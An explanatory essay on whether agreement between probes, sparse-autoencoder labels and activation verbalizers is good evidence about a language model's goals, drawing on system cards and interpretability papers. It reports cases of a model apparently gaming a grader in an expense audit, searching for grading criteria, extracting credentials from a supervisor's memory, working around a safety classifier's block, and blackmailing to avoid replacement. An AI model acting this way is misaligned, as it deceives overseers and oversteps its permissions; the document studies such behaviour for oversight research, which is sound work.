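# Agreement between self-explanations, probes and sparse-autoencoder labels as evidence about a model's goals

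## The three kinds of reading and why their agreement is cited

A large language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of computation, and the text is a small part of what it computes. Interpretability research tries to work out what the rest represents. It does this partly for safety, because people who deploy a model want to know what it is trying to achieve, and its answers may not reveal that. A goal reading is a claim about a model's aims based on its internal states.

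Researchers can't observe a model's goals directly, so they rely on indirect evidence. They train linear probes, label the features of sparse autoencoders, and ask the model, or a specially trained copy of it, to describe its internal state. Each method has known faults, but when several give the same answer, researchers often cite the agreement as a reason to believe it. The strength of that reason depends on where each answer comes from.

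### From an activation to a sentence

In an example from July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, describes an expense-auditing task. One receipt triggered several overlapping policy rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The prompt never mentioned grading. Was the model trying to get the expenses right, or to get a high score from whatever would mark the audit?

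At each token (a word or piece of a word) and each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, called an activation and written h. In the audit, the relevant activations are at the tokens where the model determines how to handle the overlap.

A linear probe turns h into a single score. The researcher picks a concept, say "someone will grade this", gathers texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, and runs the model over both sets. A simple method is to subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first, which gives a direction w. The score for a new activation is the dot product w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. A high score means that h lies further towards the first set along that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes probes for emotion concepts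 built from a similar contrast, using synthetic stories whose characters feel the emotion in question. A probe outputs no words, so the researcher supplies the name "grader probe" before anyone runs it on the audit. The probe will return a score even if the two sets of texts differed mainly in something else, such as exam vocabulary.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher does not have to choose a concept in advance. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary:

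h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so for the audit, the output at one token would be a short list of numbered features and their strengths. A reader can't interpret this list until a person or a labelling model has read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and written a short description of what those texts have in common.

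Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview and used its features to screen transcripts from training. In one episode, the model searched the filesystem for files about how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activated during the search. The activation strength was measured at that moment, but the label is a summary of other texts, which a different labeller might have summarised differently.

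Self-explanations come in two forms that are easily confused. One is the self-report, in which a researcher asks the model a question such as "Were you thinking about how this would be graded?" and the model answers as it would any other question. Nobody extracts an activation. Anthropic lists several ways this can fail: the answer may repeat phrasings from the training data, display whatever emotion training rewarded, or follow the framing of the question.

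An activation verbalizer is a copy of the model trained to describe a single activation, which is a list of numbers, in words. The researcher inserts the activation h into a fixed prompt in place of a token, and the verbalizer writes a description without access to the transcript. On the expense audit, it produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care" at the same tokens where the visible reasoning promised to note the overlap. The verbalizer is a separate network from Opus 5, which was not asked anything, so it would be a mistake to report these descriptions as Opus 5 admitting to thoughts about a grader.

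That verbalizer is one half of a natural language autoencoder, a design that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The other half, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text alone. The two halves first train on summaries written by another language model, then train together to minimize the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reasoning is that a description good enough to rebuild h must contain much of what h contains. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

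That objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text stays readable in practice and becomes more informative over training, but that it also contains confabulations. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme tends to be right even when the detail is wrong, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, points out that invented internal reasoning is a harder problem than invented details about the passage, because readers can't check it against the transcript.

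The published audit case was also selected. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator access to the verbalizer's output and told it to look for internal states that conflicted with the stated reasoning or went beyond it. Other monitors had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early snapshot of the model. The first theme listed in the results was tasks represented as graded evaluations. Because of this selection, the case fairly illustrates what such a readout looks like but is weak evidence of how often the model thinks about graders.

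### What agreement is meant to establish

Suppose the other readings had agreed with the verbalizer's output. A grader probe scores high at those tokens, a feature labelled "grading criteria" is active, and the model, when asked, replies that it was wondering how strict the marking would be. (Only the verbalizer's output was recorded; the other readings are invented for this example.) Most people would feel surer that the model's processing had something to do with a grader.

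Psychologists long ago had to justify treating agreement between measures as evidence, because traits such as self-esteem, like a model's goals, cannot be observed directly. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) argued that a new test needs two kinds of support. Convergent validity is the extent to which different measures of the same thing agree. For example, two tests of basic mathematics should rank pupils in much the same order. Discriminant validity is the extent to which measures of different things are not strongly correlated. Scores on a self-esteem questionnaire, for instance, should not track intelligence. Campbell and Fiske proposed examining both kinds of validity in a single table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

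The second requirement is easy to forget when the readings are about a language model. If the grader probe, the grading feature and the verbalizer all respond to the audit, they converge. But if they respond just as strongly when the model summarises a news story about school exams, they have converged on the topic of grading, and their agreement adds very little support to the claim about the model's goals. Single readings do have this problem. When Anthropic screened training transcripts with SAE features, it had to remove groups of transcripts in which a feature had activated only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

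Campbell and Fiske's two notions describe patterns among measurements. To get from a pattern to a degree of belief takes a third idea, this one from probability theory. Two readings are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, an error in one says nothing about whether the other errs. In symbols, with H for the claim and A and B for two positive readings:

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H), and the same with "not H" in place of H.

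The words "once the truth is fixed" matter. Two good thermometers in the same room rise and fall together because both follow the temperature, and that is no reason to distrust them. But if both hang over the same radiator, they will agree on a reading that is too high for the room.

Suppose a grader probe and a verbalizer each give a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where the model has no interest in its score. If their errors are conditionally independent, both give a false alarm in 1 percent of such cases. If their false alarms always coincide, the figure stays at 10 percent, and the second reading adds nothing. The observed agreement looks the same in both situations, so a high correlation between two readings cannot show that their errors are independent, and may even be a sign that they are not.

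### How the inference appears in practice

The clearest published statement of the inference concerns emotion concepts rather than goals. In its April 2026 welfare assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined behaviour, self-reports and emotion probes. It counts agreement between the probes and either behaviour or self-reports as "modest evidence" that each of the three measures reflects something real in how the model deals with its circumstances.

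Anthropic then cautions that the probes respond to emotion concepts that apply to any character in the text, including the user or a fictional person, so a high reading may not be about the model. The probes also reflect the current context and upcoming words more than any lasting state. Anthropic declines to treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience, and calls the reliability of self-reports "highly uncertain".

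"Modest" seems the right word for the agreement. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending, and compared the probe readings with a language model's scores for the emotion expressed in the answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is), so the two measures share between 3 and 21 percent of their variance. They could agree even this much without either measuring anything more lasting, if the probe mostly reflects the text Mythos Preview is about to write and the language model scores that same text.

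Another agreement reported in the same card is weaker than its summary suggests. Anthropic says it trusts self-reports slightly more partly because the model's stated task preferences correlate with representations of emotion concepts "such as valence". In the detailed results for four Claude models, the correlation with arousal (how intense an emotion is) ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, while the correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The models seem to represent something like heightened engagement on tasks they choose, which is different from representing those tasks as pleasant.

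The card's alignment chapter gives an example more closely related to goals. A user asked Mythos Preview to push a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials. After the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. A feature related to security risks and data leaks activated early and grew stronger during the memory scan. The verbalizer's output described "attempting to extract secrets from an active Python process's memory". Anthropic judged the feature and the description consistent and concluded that both indicate some awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

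Anthropic then speculated that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals had outweighed its assessment of the risk. A feature and a verbalizer had agreed on the sensitivity of the action, but for this claim about a goal, Anthropic cited only features, including one for persisting after failure and one that activates on phrases like "jackpot". It fairly labelled the claim as speculation, but a hurried reader could still assume that the agreement about sensitivity also covered the desire.

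Agreement can also depend on how charitably someone reads the outputs. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features related to evasion and secrecy activated, but the verbalizer's text presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic called the two "congruent", on the grounds that the features track the act of getting round a check rather than a belief that doing so is wrong. That may well be correct, but the same features would have fitted a guilty-sounding text at least as well, so they are only weak evidence for this one.

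Later cards give more space to the weaknesses of the individual readings. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote of "uncertainties around the reliability and interpretation of internals-based methods" for welfare questions, and added that broader training will shape self-reports indirectly even when nobody targets them. The welfare chapter for Opus 5 has no section on emotion probes like the one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model's own most frequent concern was the validity of its self-reports. Mowshowitz's blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the welfare assessment in the November card for those models "contained few surprises", which suggests continuity but does not settle whether the sentence on convergence still stands. None of these statements describes the value of agreement as more than "modest".

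Anthropic's researchers also use other kinds of checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up their case studies by inspecting training data and by running steering experiments, which alter activations and observe how the model's behavior changes. Anthropic says it tries to corroborate findings "with independent methods" before fully trusting them. A probe, a feature label and a verbalizer are different methods, but they may not be fully independent, because they may read the same activation, from the same passage of text, with the help of the same family of language models. In the expense audit, all of them might point to a grader even if the model had only been trying to add up the receipts. Anyone assessing such a claim therefore has to ask whether the readings could all have agreed even if the claim were false.

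## Stating the claim and scoring agreement

Someone has to write the claim down before asking whether the readings could have agreed on it even if it were false. "The model was thinking about the grader" is too loose, because it could mean that an activation carried some information about grading, or that the model wants high scores and will go out of its way to get them. A probe, a feature label and a verbalizer's text can easily agree on the weaker claim, and a report can then cite that agreement as evidence for the stronger one.

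### A ladder of claims

Four claims are worth keeping apart. For the expense audit they would read:

1. The activations represent grading. At these tokens they carry information about it.
2. The representation is about the model itself. It concerns the task the model is doing now, and not an exam in a news story or a user's worries about a test.
3. The representation affects behaviour. Without it, the model would have handled the overlapping charges differently.
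4. The model has a goal that persists across situations. In different tasks, and when the usual route is blocked, it acts so as to raise its score.

The order is only rough, because a representation can affect behaviour without being about the model itself. Emotion concepts are a well-studied example. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories like those behind the Mythos Preview probes to find a direction for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" direction was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although only one digit had changed.

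The direction alone doesn't show whose emotion it represents. The researchers generated dialogues, choosing the human's and the assistant's emotions independently, and found nearly the same directions whether the human or the assistant was speaking. Replacing the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The current speaker and the other speaker had separate directions, so a high reading during the assistant's turn is some evidence about the assistant, but only as it would be for any other speaking character.

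These general-purpose directions still influence what the assistant does. In one scenario, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and without intervention it did so 22 percent of the time. Across such scenarios, adding the "desperate" direction to the activations raised the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or irrelevant to the topic. On held-out dialogues, it identified the correct emotion from fifteen options 39 to 83 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had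 learned quirks of the training dialogues. Judged by held-out accuracy alone, the classifier would have seemed to detect a lasting emotional state. Such a state may still exist in a form that a linear probe can't find.

### How far each reading can reach

A probe or an SAE feature can support a claim about representation with little other evidence. To support a claim about the model itself, the researcher has to choose a contrast that isolates it, for example by comparing texts in which the assistant is being tested with texts in which a fictional student is. A claim about behaviour needs an intervention, and a feature label is a poor substitute.

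A label usually summarises the texts that activate the feature most, so it describes when the feature is active and may not describe what the feature does to the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The feature's top texts typically began with some version of "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added the feature's direction to the model's activations at several strengths and asked the model questions about its identity. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5 percent without steering to 34.4 percent at a moderate strength and zero at double that strength, as the model shifted to contemplative answers about the nature of thought. If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should not have made disclaimers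 rarer.

Most of those contemplative answers were repetitive, so the Qwen result seems partly due to the model's output breaking down. The result was cleaner on Gemma-2-2B, another small model. Subtracting a feature with a similar label raised the share of answers with a collective "we" from 5.6 percent to 100 percent, and about nine in ten answers stayed free of repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other that switched behavior cleanly, so the study is better evidence that such labels exist than that they are common.

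Even when a feature's label matches its effect, the effect may be small. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and found features that activated for particular names in a sentence-completion task. Removing these features shifted the model's preference in the expected direction, but the model still completed 98 percent of prompts correctly with fifteen removed at once. More selective features also tended to have smaller effects (r = −0.56). Munigety therefore treats a selective feature as a candidate until an intervention changes behaviour in the predicted direction.

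Verbalizer text is harder to classify, because a sentence can express any of the four claims. "The grader likely won't care" reads like the model's thought about its own situation. Anthropic's stated policy is to draw a narrower conclusion from such text, treating repeated mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence that this concept is represented". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason not to infer more. The training objective rewards text that identifies an activation, and a wrong description can do that, just as "the man drinking the martini" can pick out the right guest when his glass holds water.

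An intervention can test whether what a verbalizer describes affects the model's behaviour. In a toy experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They edited the verbalizer's text to mention a penalty instead of the reward and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation. With that change, odd answers became much more common. This is decent evidence that the represented reward affected the answer, but poor evidence of a lasting interest in reward, because the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not reproduce through the public interface.

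A self-report is phrased in the first person, so it always sounds like a claim about the model itself. The model can report a lasting goal as easily as a passing thought, and the phrasing is not evidence for or against either one.

None of these readings can establish a lasting goal if taken at only one point in one transcript. To establish one, a researcher would want to find the same representation in different tasks, pushing behaviour towards the same outcome even when the means have to change. A single episode is usually consistent with several goals. When Mythos Preview searched for credentials, a wish to please the user, to finish the task or to get a high score would have led to much the same behaviour.

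### Risky, wrong or legitimate

That hunt shows that readings can agree on a weak claim without clearly supporting a stronger one. Besides the data-leak feature, Anthropic tracked a feature for unsafe or risky code. It activated on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model suggested using debugging tools to dump another process's memory. The verbalizer's text described the activity as "a secret exfiltration mechanism" and included the words "longshot" and "risky". The two readings agree that the activations represented the action as risky, but Anthropic found no clear evidence in either that the model knew the action was wrong.

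Anthropic also tested how the risky-code feature affects behaviour. Subtracting it made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it stuck to ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, but this time the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative connotation, and that the connotation dominates at high strength. This is evidence that the representation affects behaviour, though nobody could have predicted the direction from the label. The verbalizer's text contributed nothing to this finding, so the causal claim is not a point of agreement between the two methods.

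The permissions case is less clear. A "policy violation" feature was active while Mythos Preview acknowledged that the safety classifier had been right to block the dangerous permissions flag. As a workaround, the model left the flag out, provided a place where the user could insert it at launch, and explained this in a comment. While it wrote the comment, another feature related to policy violations was active, along with features for evasion and secrecy. The verbalizer's text described the workaround as something the task "legitimately requires" and leaving the flag to the user as "the right call".

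The features and the quoted text come from slightly different moments. The evasion and secrecy features were active as the model wrote out the workaround, while Anthropic took the verbalizer's text from around the initial block. Ideally, two readings being compared would come from the same tokens.

The table scores both cases against written claims.

| Claim | Features | Verbalizer text | Result |
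|---|---|---|---|
| Credential search: the activations represent the action as risky | Support | Supports | Agreement |
| Credential search: the model knew the action was wrong | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Nothing to compare |
| Workaround: the activations represent getting round a check | Support | Partial support: mentions the restriction and the deferred flag | Weak agreement |
| Workaround: the model regarded the plan as wrong | Ambiguous: "policy violation" and secrecy labels | Counts against | Disagreement, or no comparison |

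The readings disagree in the last row, which matters most to someone who wants to know whether the model was trying to evade oversight. Under a looser standard, both cases could count as agreement, because in each one the features and the text concern a security-sensitive action that the model perhaps shouldn't have taken. Anthropic reads the two as congruent, which turns an apparent conflict into a match by weakening the claim. This is harmless only if the report then cites the match as evidence for the weaker claim.

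### Turning three kinds of output into one score

A probe returns a number, an SAE feature comes with a short label, and a verbalizer produces a paragraph. To compare them, a researcher has to judge whether each one supports the same written claim, counts against it, or provides no evidence either way. Researchers need the third category because an SAE may lack the relevant feature. Anthropic suspected this in a case where Mythos Preview deleted a test file and only the verbalizer's text mentioned a grader.

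Researchers have to set the rules for these verdicts before they see the data. In Munigety, the first stage of the method is to write down the hypothesis, what would count as detection, and what would count as failure. For a numerical reading, a threshold from a separate set of texts works well. For example, when Anthropic screened training transcripts, it flagged those in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

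With verbalizer text, checking more tokens also raises the chance of a false match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being evaluated if the text for any one of them did. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of tokens, independently of one another, this rule would flag about 40 percent of transcripts without such awareness. The real error rate must be far lower, because only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were flagged. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic was mistaken for a belief about the model's own situation. The researchers call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions.

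The judge should see each reading alone, without the other readings or the suspicious behaviour that prompted the search. Otherwise, a paragraph about "careful handling of outputs" can look like concealment. Mixing in texts from unrelated activations also helps, because the judge then can't assume there is something to find. The judge is often a language model, which is biased if it also wrote the labels, so people need to check a sample by hand. Two of the researchers did this for the evaluation-awareness judge on 186 verbalizer texts and agreed with it 97 percent of the time.

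### Correcting for chance

A figure like 97 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge said yes. When most cases are negative, two readings will agree on most of them even if they are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if the two readings were independent, given each one's overall share of positives. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

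Suppose a grader probe flags 10 of 100 passages, the judge finds grading in the verbalizer's text for 10, and 4 passages are in both groups. Then 84 are in neither, and the two readings agree on 88 of 100. By chance, both would be positive 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time and both negative 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If only one passage were in both groups, the readings would still agree on 82 of 100, but kappa would be zero.

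By the same formula, the judge's 97 percent agreement with the researchers gives a kappa of 0.94 if half of the 186 texts were positive, and 0.83 if one in ten were. Either would be good, but kappa here measures agreement about what the verbalizer's text said, not whether the text was right about the model.

The correction matters more when researchers single out cases that both methods flag. In its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test, and compared it with a judge's verdicts on verbalizer text. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verdicts. But both methods flagged some transcripts, which gave Anthropic "greater confidence" that the awareness in them was genuine, and it presented four examples from the probe's top 5 percent. About 7.6 percent of turns in the audit showed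 evaluation awareness in some form. If both rates apply to turns, two unrelated methods would both flag 5 percent of 7.6 percent, or 38 turns per 10,000, so four good examples would be easy to find whether or not the methods were related. The excess over 38 per 10,000 is more useful, and the weak correlation suggests that it is modest.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared errors. If a probe and a verbalizer both label the topic of grading as an interest in grades, their kappa will be high.

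### Penalizing descriptions that fit anything

When a comparison does not reduce to yes or no, mismatched pairs can provide the chance level. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses them to rescale a verbalizer's reconstruction score. It subtracts the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations from the score, then divides by one minus that average, which is the same form as kappa. A researcher could apply this to feature labels by pairing each verbalizer text with the features from a different activation and counting how often the judge still finds support for the text. The mismatched activation should come from a similar transcript, because almost any description of a coding session will match that session's features better than those of a cookery blog.

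This exposes vague descriptions such as "the model is weighing its options", which would fit nearly every step of a long task. Researchers who label SAE features have faced the same problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) scores a label by whether a second model can use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. A vague label should fail because it fits both kinds of text. A verbalizer could be tested similarly by showing the judge one description and five sets of feature labels, and asking which set came from the same activation as the description.

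Detailed prose can hide vagueness too. Dingeto replaced specific claims in a published Qwen-2.5-7B verbalizer's descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on the rescaled measure, but changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 specific claims. When a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28 percent of the time, so the true share is probably higher. Still, the score held up when the descriptions were paraphrased and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist.

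Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored how well SAE features supported their verbalizers' claims. They found strong agreement overall, but say it is hard to measure precisely because the claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. Over the same training runs, the verbalizers made false claims about the input at a substantial and roughly constant rate. These results are compatible because a feature for Korean history supports a description equally well whether it names the right king or the wrong one. An interpretation of a model's goals usually depends on this kind of detail. A feature labelled "grading criteria" would support "the model is reading the criteria to follow them" and "the model is looking for a way to fool the grader" equally well.

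## Checking whether one reading was built from another

A specific description can match a feature label simply because the model that wrote it learned to write such labels. Suppose a researcher gives an explainer model the direction of a feature labelled "grading criteria" and gets back "standards for marking work". If the explainer was trained on thousands of labels from the same SAE dictionary, the match may show little more than that it learned to imitate them.

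Two readings agree by construction when the procedure behind one would have pushed it towards the other whether or not the claim was true. To judge how far this applies, a researcher has to trace who chose each reading's concept, which examples shaped it, and where its words came from. These can have different sources. For example, a grader probe takes its concept and examples from the researcher, while a feature label takes its examples from a large collection of text and its words from a labelling model.

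### Explanations without training

An older method is a useful baseline because it used no labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues described it in a 2024 Alignment Forum post, *Self-explaining SAE features*. They asked an unmodified model what a word means, but inserted a feature's direction in place of the word. When the model's answer matched an existing label, the match could not have come from training on labels.

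The method was unreliable because the result depends heavily on how strongly the direction is inserted, according to *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026). Most features work only within a narrow range of strengths, and outside it the model still writes fluent text that is unrelated to the feature. For a feature that activates on event-handling code, a Llama model not trained for this task described a small hill at one strength, an alarm at another and a formal meeting at a third.

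This fragility makes it easy to build agreement back in by accident. A researcher who tries several strengths and keeps the explanation closest to the label has used the label to choose it. Pepper and colleagues instead chose among candidate explanations by testing whether text written to fit each one activated the feature, then scored the chosen one again on new text.

### Explainers trained on feature labels

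Fine-tuning makes the answers much more reliable, but it also trains the explainer on the labels. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and their labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. They trained the explainer to write a feature's label from its direction. They tested it on 1,550 held-out features, using a language model to rate each description's similarity to the Neuronpedia label from 0 to 100.

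The baselines reached some of this agreement without a trained explainer. The untrained model scored 40 with the best of five attempts, and a simple lookup, which copied the label of the most similar training feature, scored 58.5. So a feature that is new to the explainer can still have a label that is the same as, or close to, one in the training data. In the data that Pepper and colleagues used, 51 features shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". The self-trained explainer clearly beat the lookup, so it did more than copy labels from similar features, but the similarity rating still measures agreement with a labelling model.

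The same issue arises with *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 feature–label pairs from Neuronpedia. A language model first removed labels that were vague or poorly supported by the texts that most strongly activated the feature. On 1,000 held-out features that passed the same filter, the best version's descriptions agreed with the labels 52.3 percent of the time. Agreement was 56.1 percent on 1,000 features that met a stricter standard, and 80.5 percent on 200 features that met the stricter standard and came from the start of the dictionary. Without fine-tuning, the same model's descriptions agreed with the labels between 1.2 and 2.5 percent of the time.

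Training on only 1,500 pairs raised the first figure from 1.6 to 36.4 percent. The pairs may have taught the model to describe information it could already read from the direction, or they may have taught it which labels to give. Testing agreement with more labels of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish correctness and warn that the verbalizer may inherit errors from the labels.

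A verbalizer trained on one model can also label another model's features. Meng and colleagues used a linear map to pass features from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 27-billion-parameter verbalizer, which then agreed with the small model's labels slightly more often than a verbalizer trained on the small model did. This is useful for anyone who needs labels cheaply. But if an auditor found a "wants approval" feature in both models this way, the second finding would not be an independent replication, because the verbalizer learned to describe both models' features from the same set of labels.

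Pepper and colleagues changed far less of the model. They left it frozen and trained only a small adapter, which in its simplest form is

f(h) = αh + b

Here h is the direction to explain, α is a single number, and b is a list of numbers as long as h. For Llama-3.1-8B, α and b together contain 4,097 trainable numbers. The training data were 45,418 feature directions with their existing labels for the 8-billion-parameter model and 61,521 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

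In their main test, they asked the model to write short conversations that fitted a description, then counted how many activated the feature. This test did not rely on the wording of the labels. On held-out features of the larger Llama model, the best adapter's descriptions succeeded 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for the original labels and 48.1 percent for untrained explanations. The adapter had six candidates per feature, so a fairer comparison is with the original label plus five paraphrases, which scored 60.4 percent. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter had no advantage, scoring 38.9 percent against 39.1 percent for the paraphrases.

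The Llama result is better evidence than a match in wording, because the feature had to activate, but it doesn't show that every part of the description came from the feature. The list b, which is the same for every input, accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement in predicting held-out labels. When Pepper and colleagues gave one adapter a direction of all zeros, it produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Such phrasing can therefore appear when there is nothing to describe. An auditor looking for goals should be wary of it, since "the assistant is" makes a topic read like a claim about the model.

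### Verbalizers that start from summaries

Activation verbalizers are less directly tied to feature labels. Their training starts with summaries because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a plain copy of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, each covering a passage up to a random cut-off point. After this stage, the verbalizer and reconstructor recovered 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, about half of what they recovered after joint training.

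Joint training rewards reconstruction and uses no feature labels, so it doesn't train the verbalizer to match those labels, as SAEVerbalizer's training does. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the summaries' style, short paragraphs under bold topic headings, persisted through the later training. The habit of describing a passage may persist too, so "a task with strict marking criteria" could be more a summary of the prompt than a report of what the model was doing with it. If a Claude model also wrote the feature labels, both readings partly reflect what Claude models tend to mention, and they may share errors because language models often make similar mistakes.

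One case study tests whether the verbalizer's text contains more than a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line mentioned a carrot and ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. This is weak evidence, because a good summariser could guess the rhyme. But when the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text and steered the model with that edit, as in the odd-number experiment, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it suggests that the text reflected a plan the model was using, even if the summaries shaped its style.

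### Features and probes from the same pairs

Sometimes the shared ingredient is a set of examples. An SAE may have more than 100,000 features, and a researcher who already has a concept in mind will often look for the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Meng and colleagues call this a top-down method and point out that it depends on people's hypotheses about what to look for.If the same pairs also serve to make a probe, the two readings are closely related mathematically. Let μ₁ be the average activation on prompts that mention grading and μ₀ the average on matching prompts that don't. The simple probe direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀. An SAE typically computes the strength of feature i as eᵢ·h + cᵢ, or zero if that is negative, where eᵢ is a learned direction and cᵢ a constant. If a feature is active on all the prompts, the difference between its average strengths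 on the two sets is

eᵢ·μ₁ − eᵢ·μ₀ = eᵢ·w

The feature with the largest difference is therefore the one whose detecting direction has the largest dot product with the probe. This is only approximately true, because most features are inactive on most prompts. The feature and the probe will still tend to agree on those pairs, and if the pairs differ mainly in exam vocabulary, both probably detect exam vocabulary.

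In a large dictionary, it is easy to find a feature that separates a few prompt pairs by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features, and each is equally likely to be stronger on either prompt of a pair. We would then expect about 128 features to be stronger on the grading prompt every time with ten pairs, but only about 0.1 with twenty. Silent features make the true numbers lower, but a handful of pairs is clearly too few to rule out chance.

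Held-out examples are a useful test only if they differ from the training examples in more than their subject. Pepper and colleagues also trained adapters on directions from contrasting prompts. To get these directions, they ran the model on "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and subtracted the average activation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training descriptions. The most flexible adapter's descriptions identified held-out topics 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for untrained explanations. On SAE features, the same adapter did worse than no training, with 22.1 percent against 30.1 on one dictionary and 32.0 against 36.4 on another. A grader probe tested only on new prompts from its own template could likewise score well and still transfer poorly.

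The label of a feature chosen this way can still add evidence, because the labelling model was given the feature's top texts from a general collection and not the pairs. If the best-separating feature is labelled "grading criteria", that is some evidence that the pairs captured grading. The evidence is much weaker if the researcher went through the best fifty features to find one with a suitable label.

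### Information beyond the labels

A trained explainer's descriptions can still contain information that its training labels lack. Li and colleagues trained several models on the same features and labels, so a difference between their scores can't come from the labels. A language model called a simulator then predicted from each description where the feature would activate. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1 on its own held-out features, and Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 40.6 on the same features. The Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3. The gap between the models was much wider on whole activations, which had no labels to imitate and where Llama scored 49.7 and Qwen 21.1.

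The errors support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with the lowest similarity rating and found that only about 27 percent were clear failures of the explainer. About 44 percent were due to poor labels. For example, one feature activated on phrases like "rather than". Its label mentioned computational processes, but the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. The simulator was itself trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may favour descriptions written in their style. But that wouldn't explain why Llama did better than Qwen, since both had learned the style.

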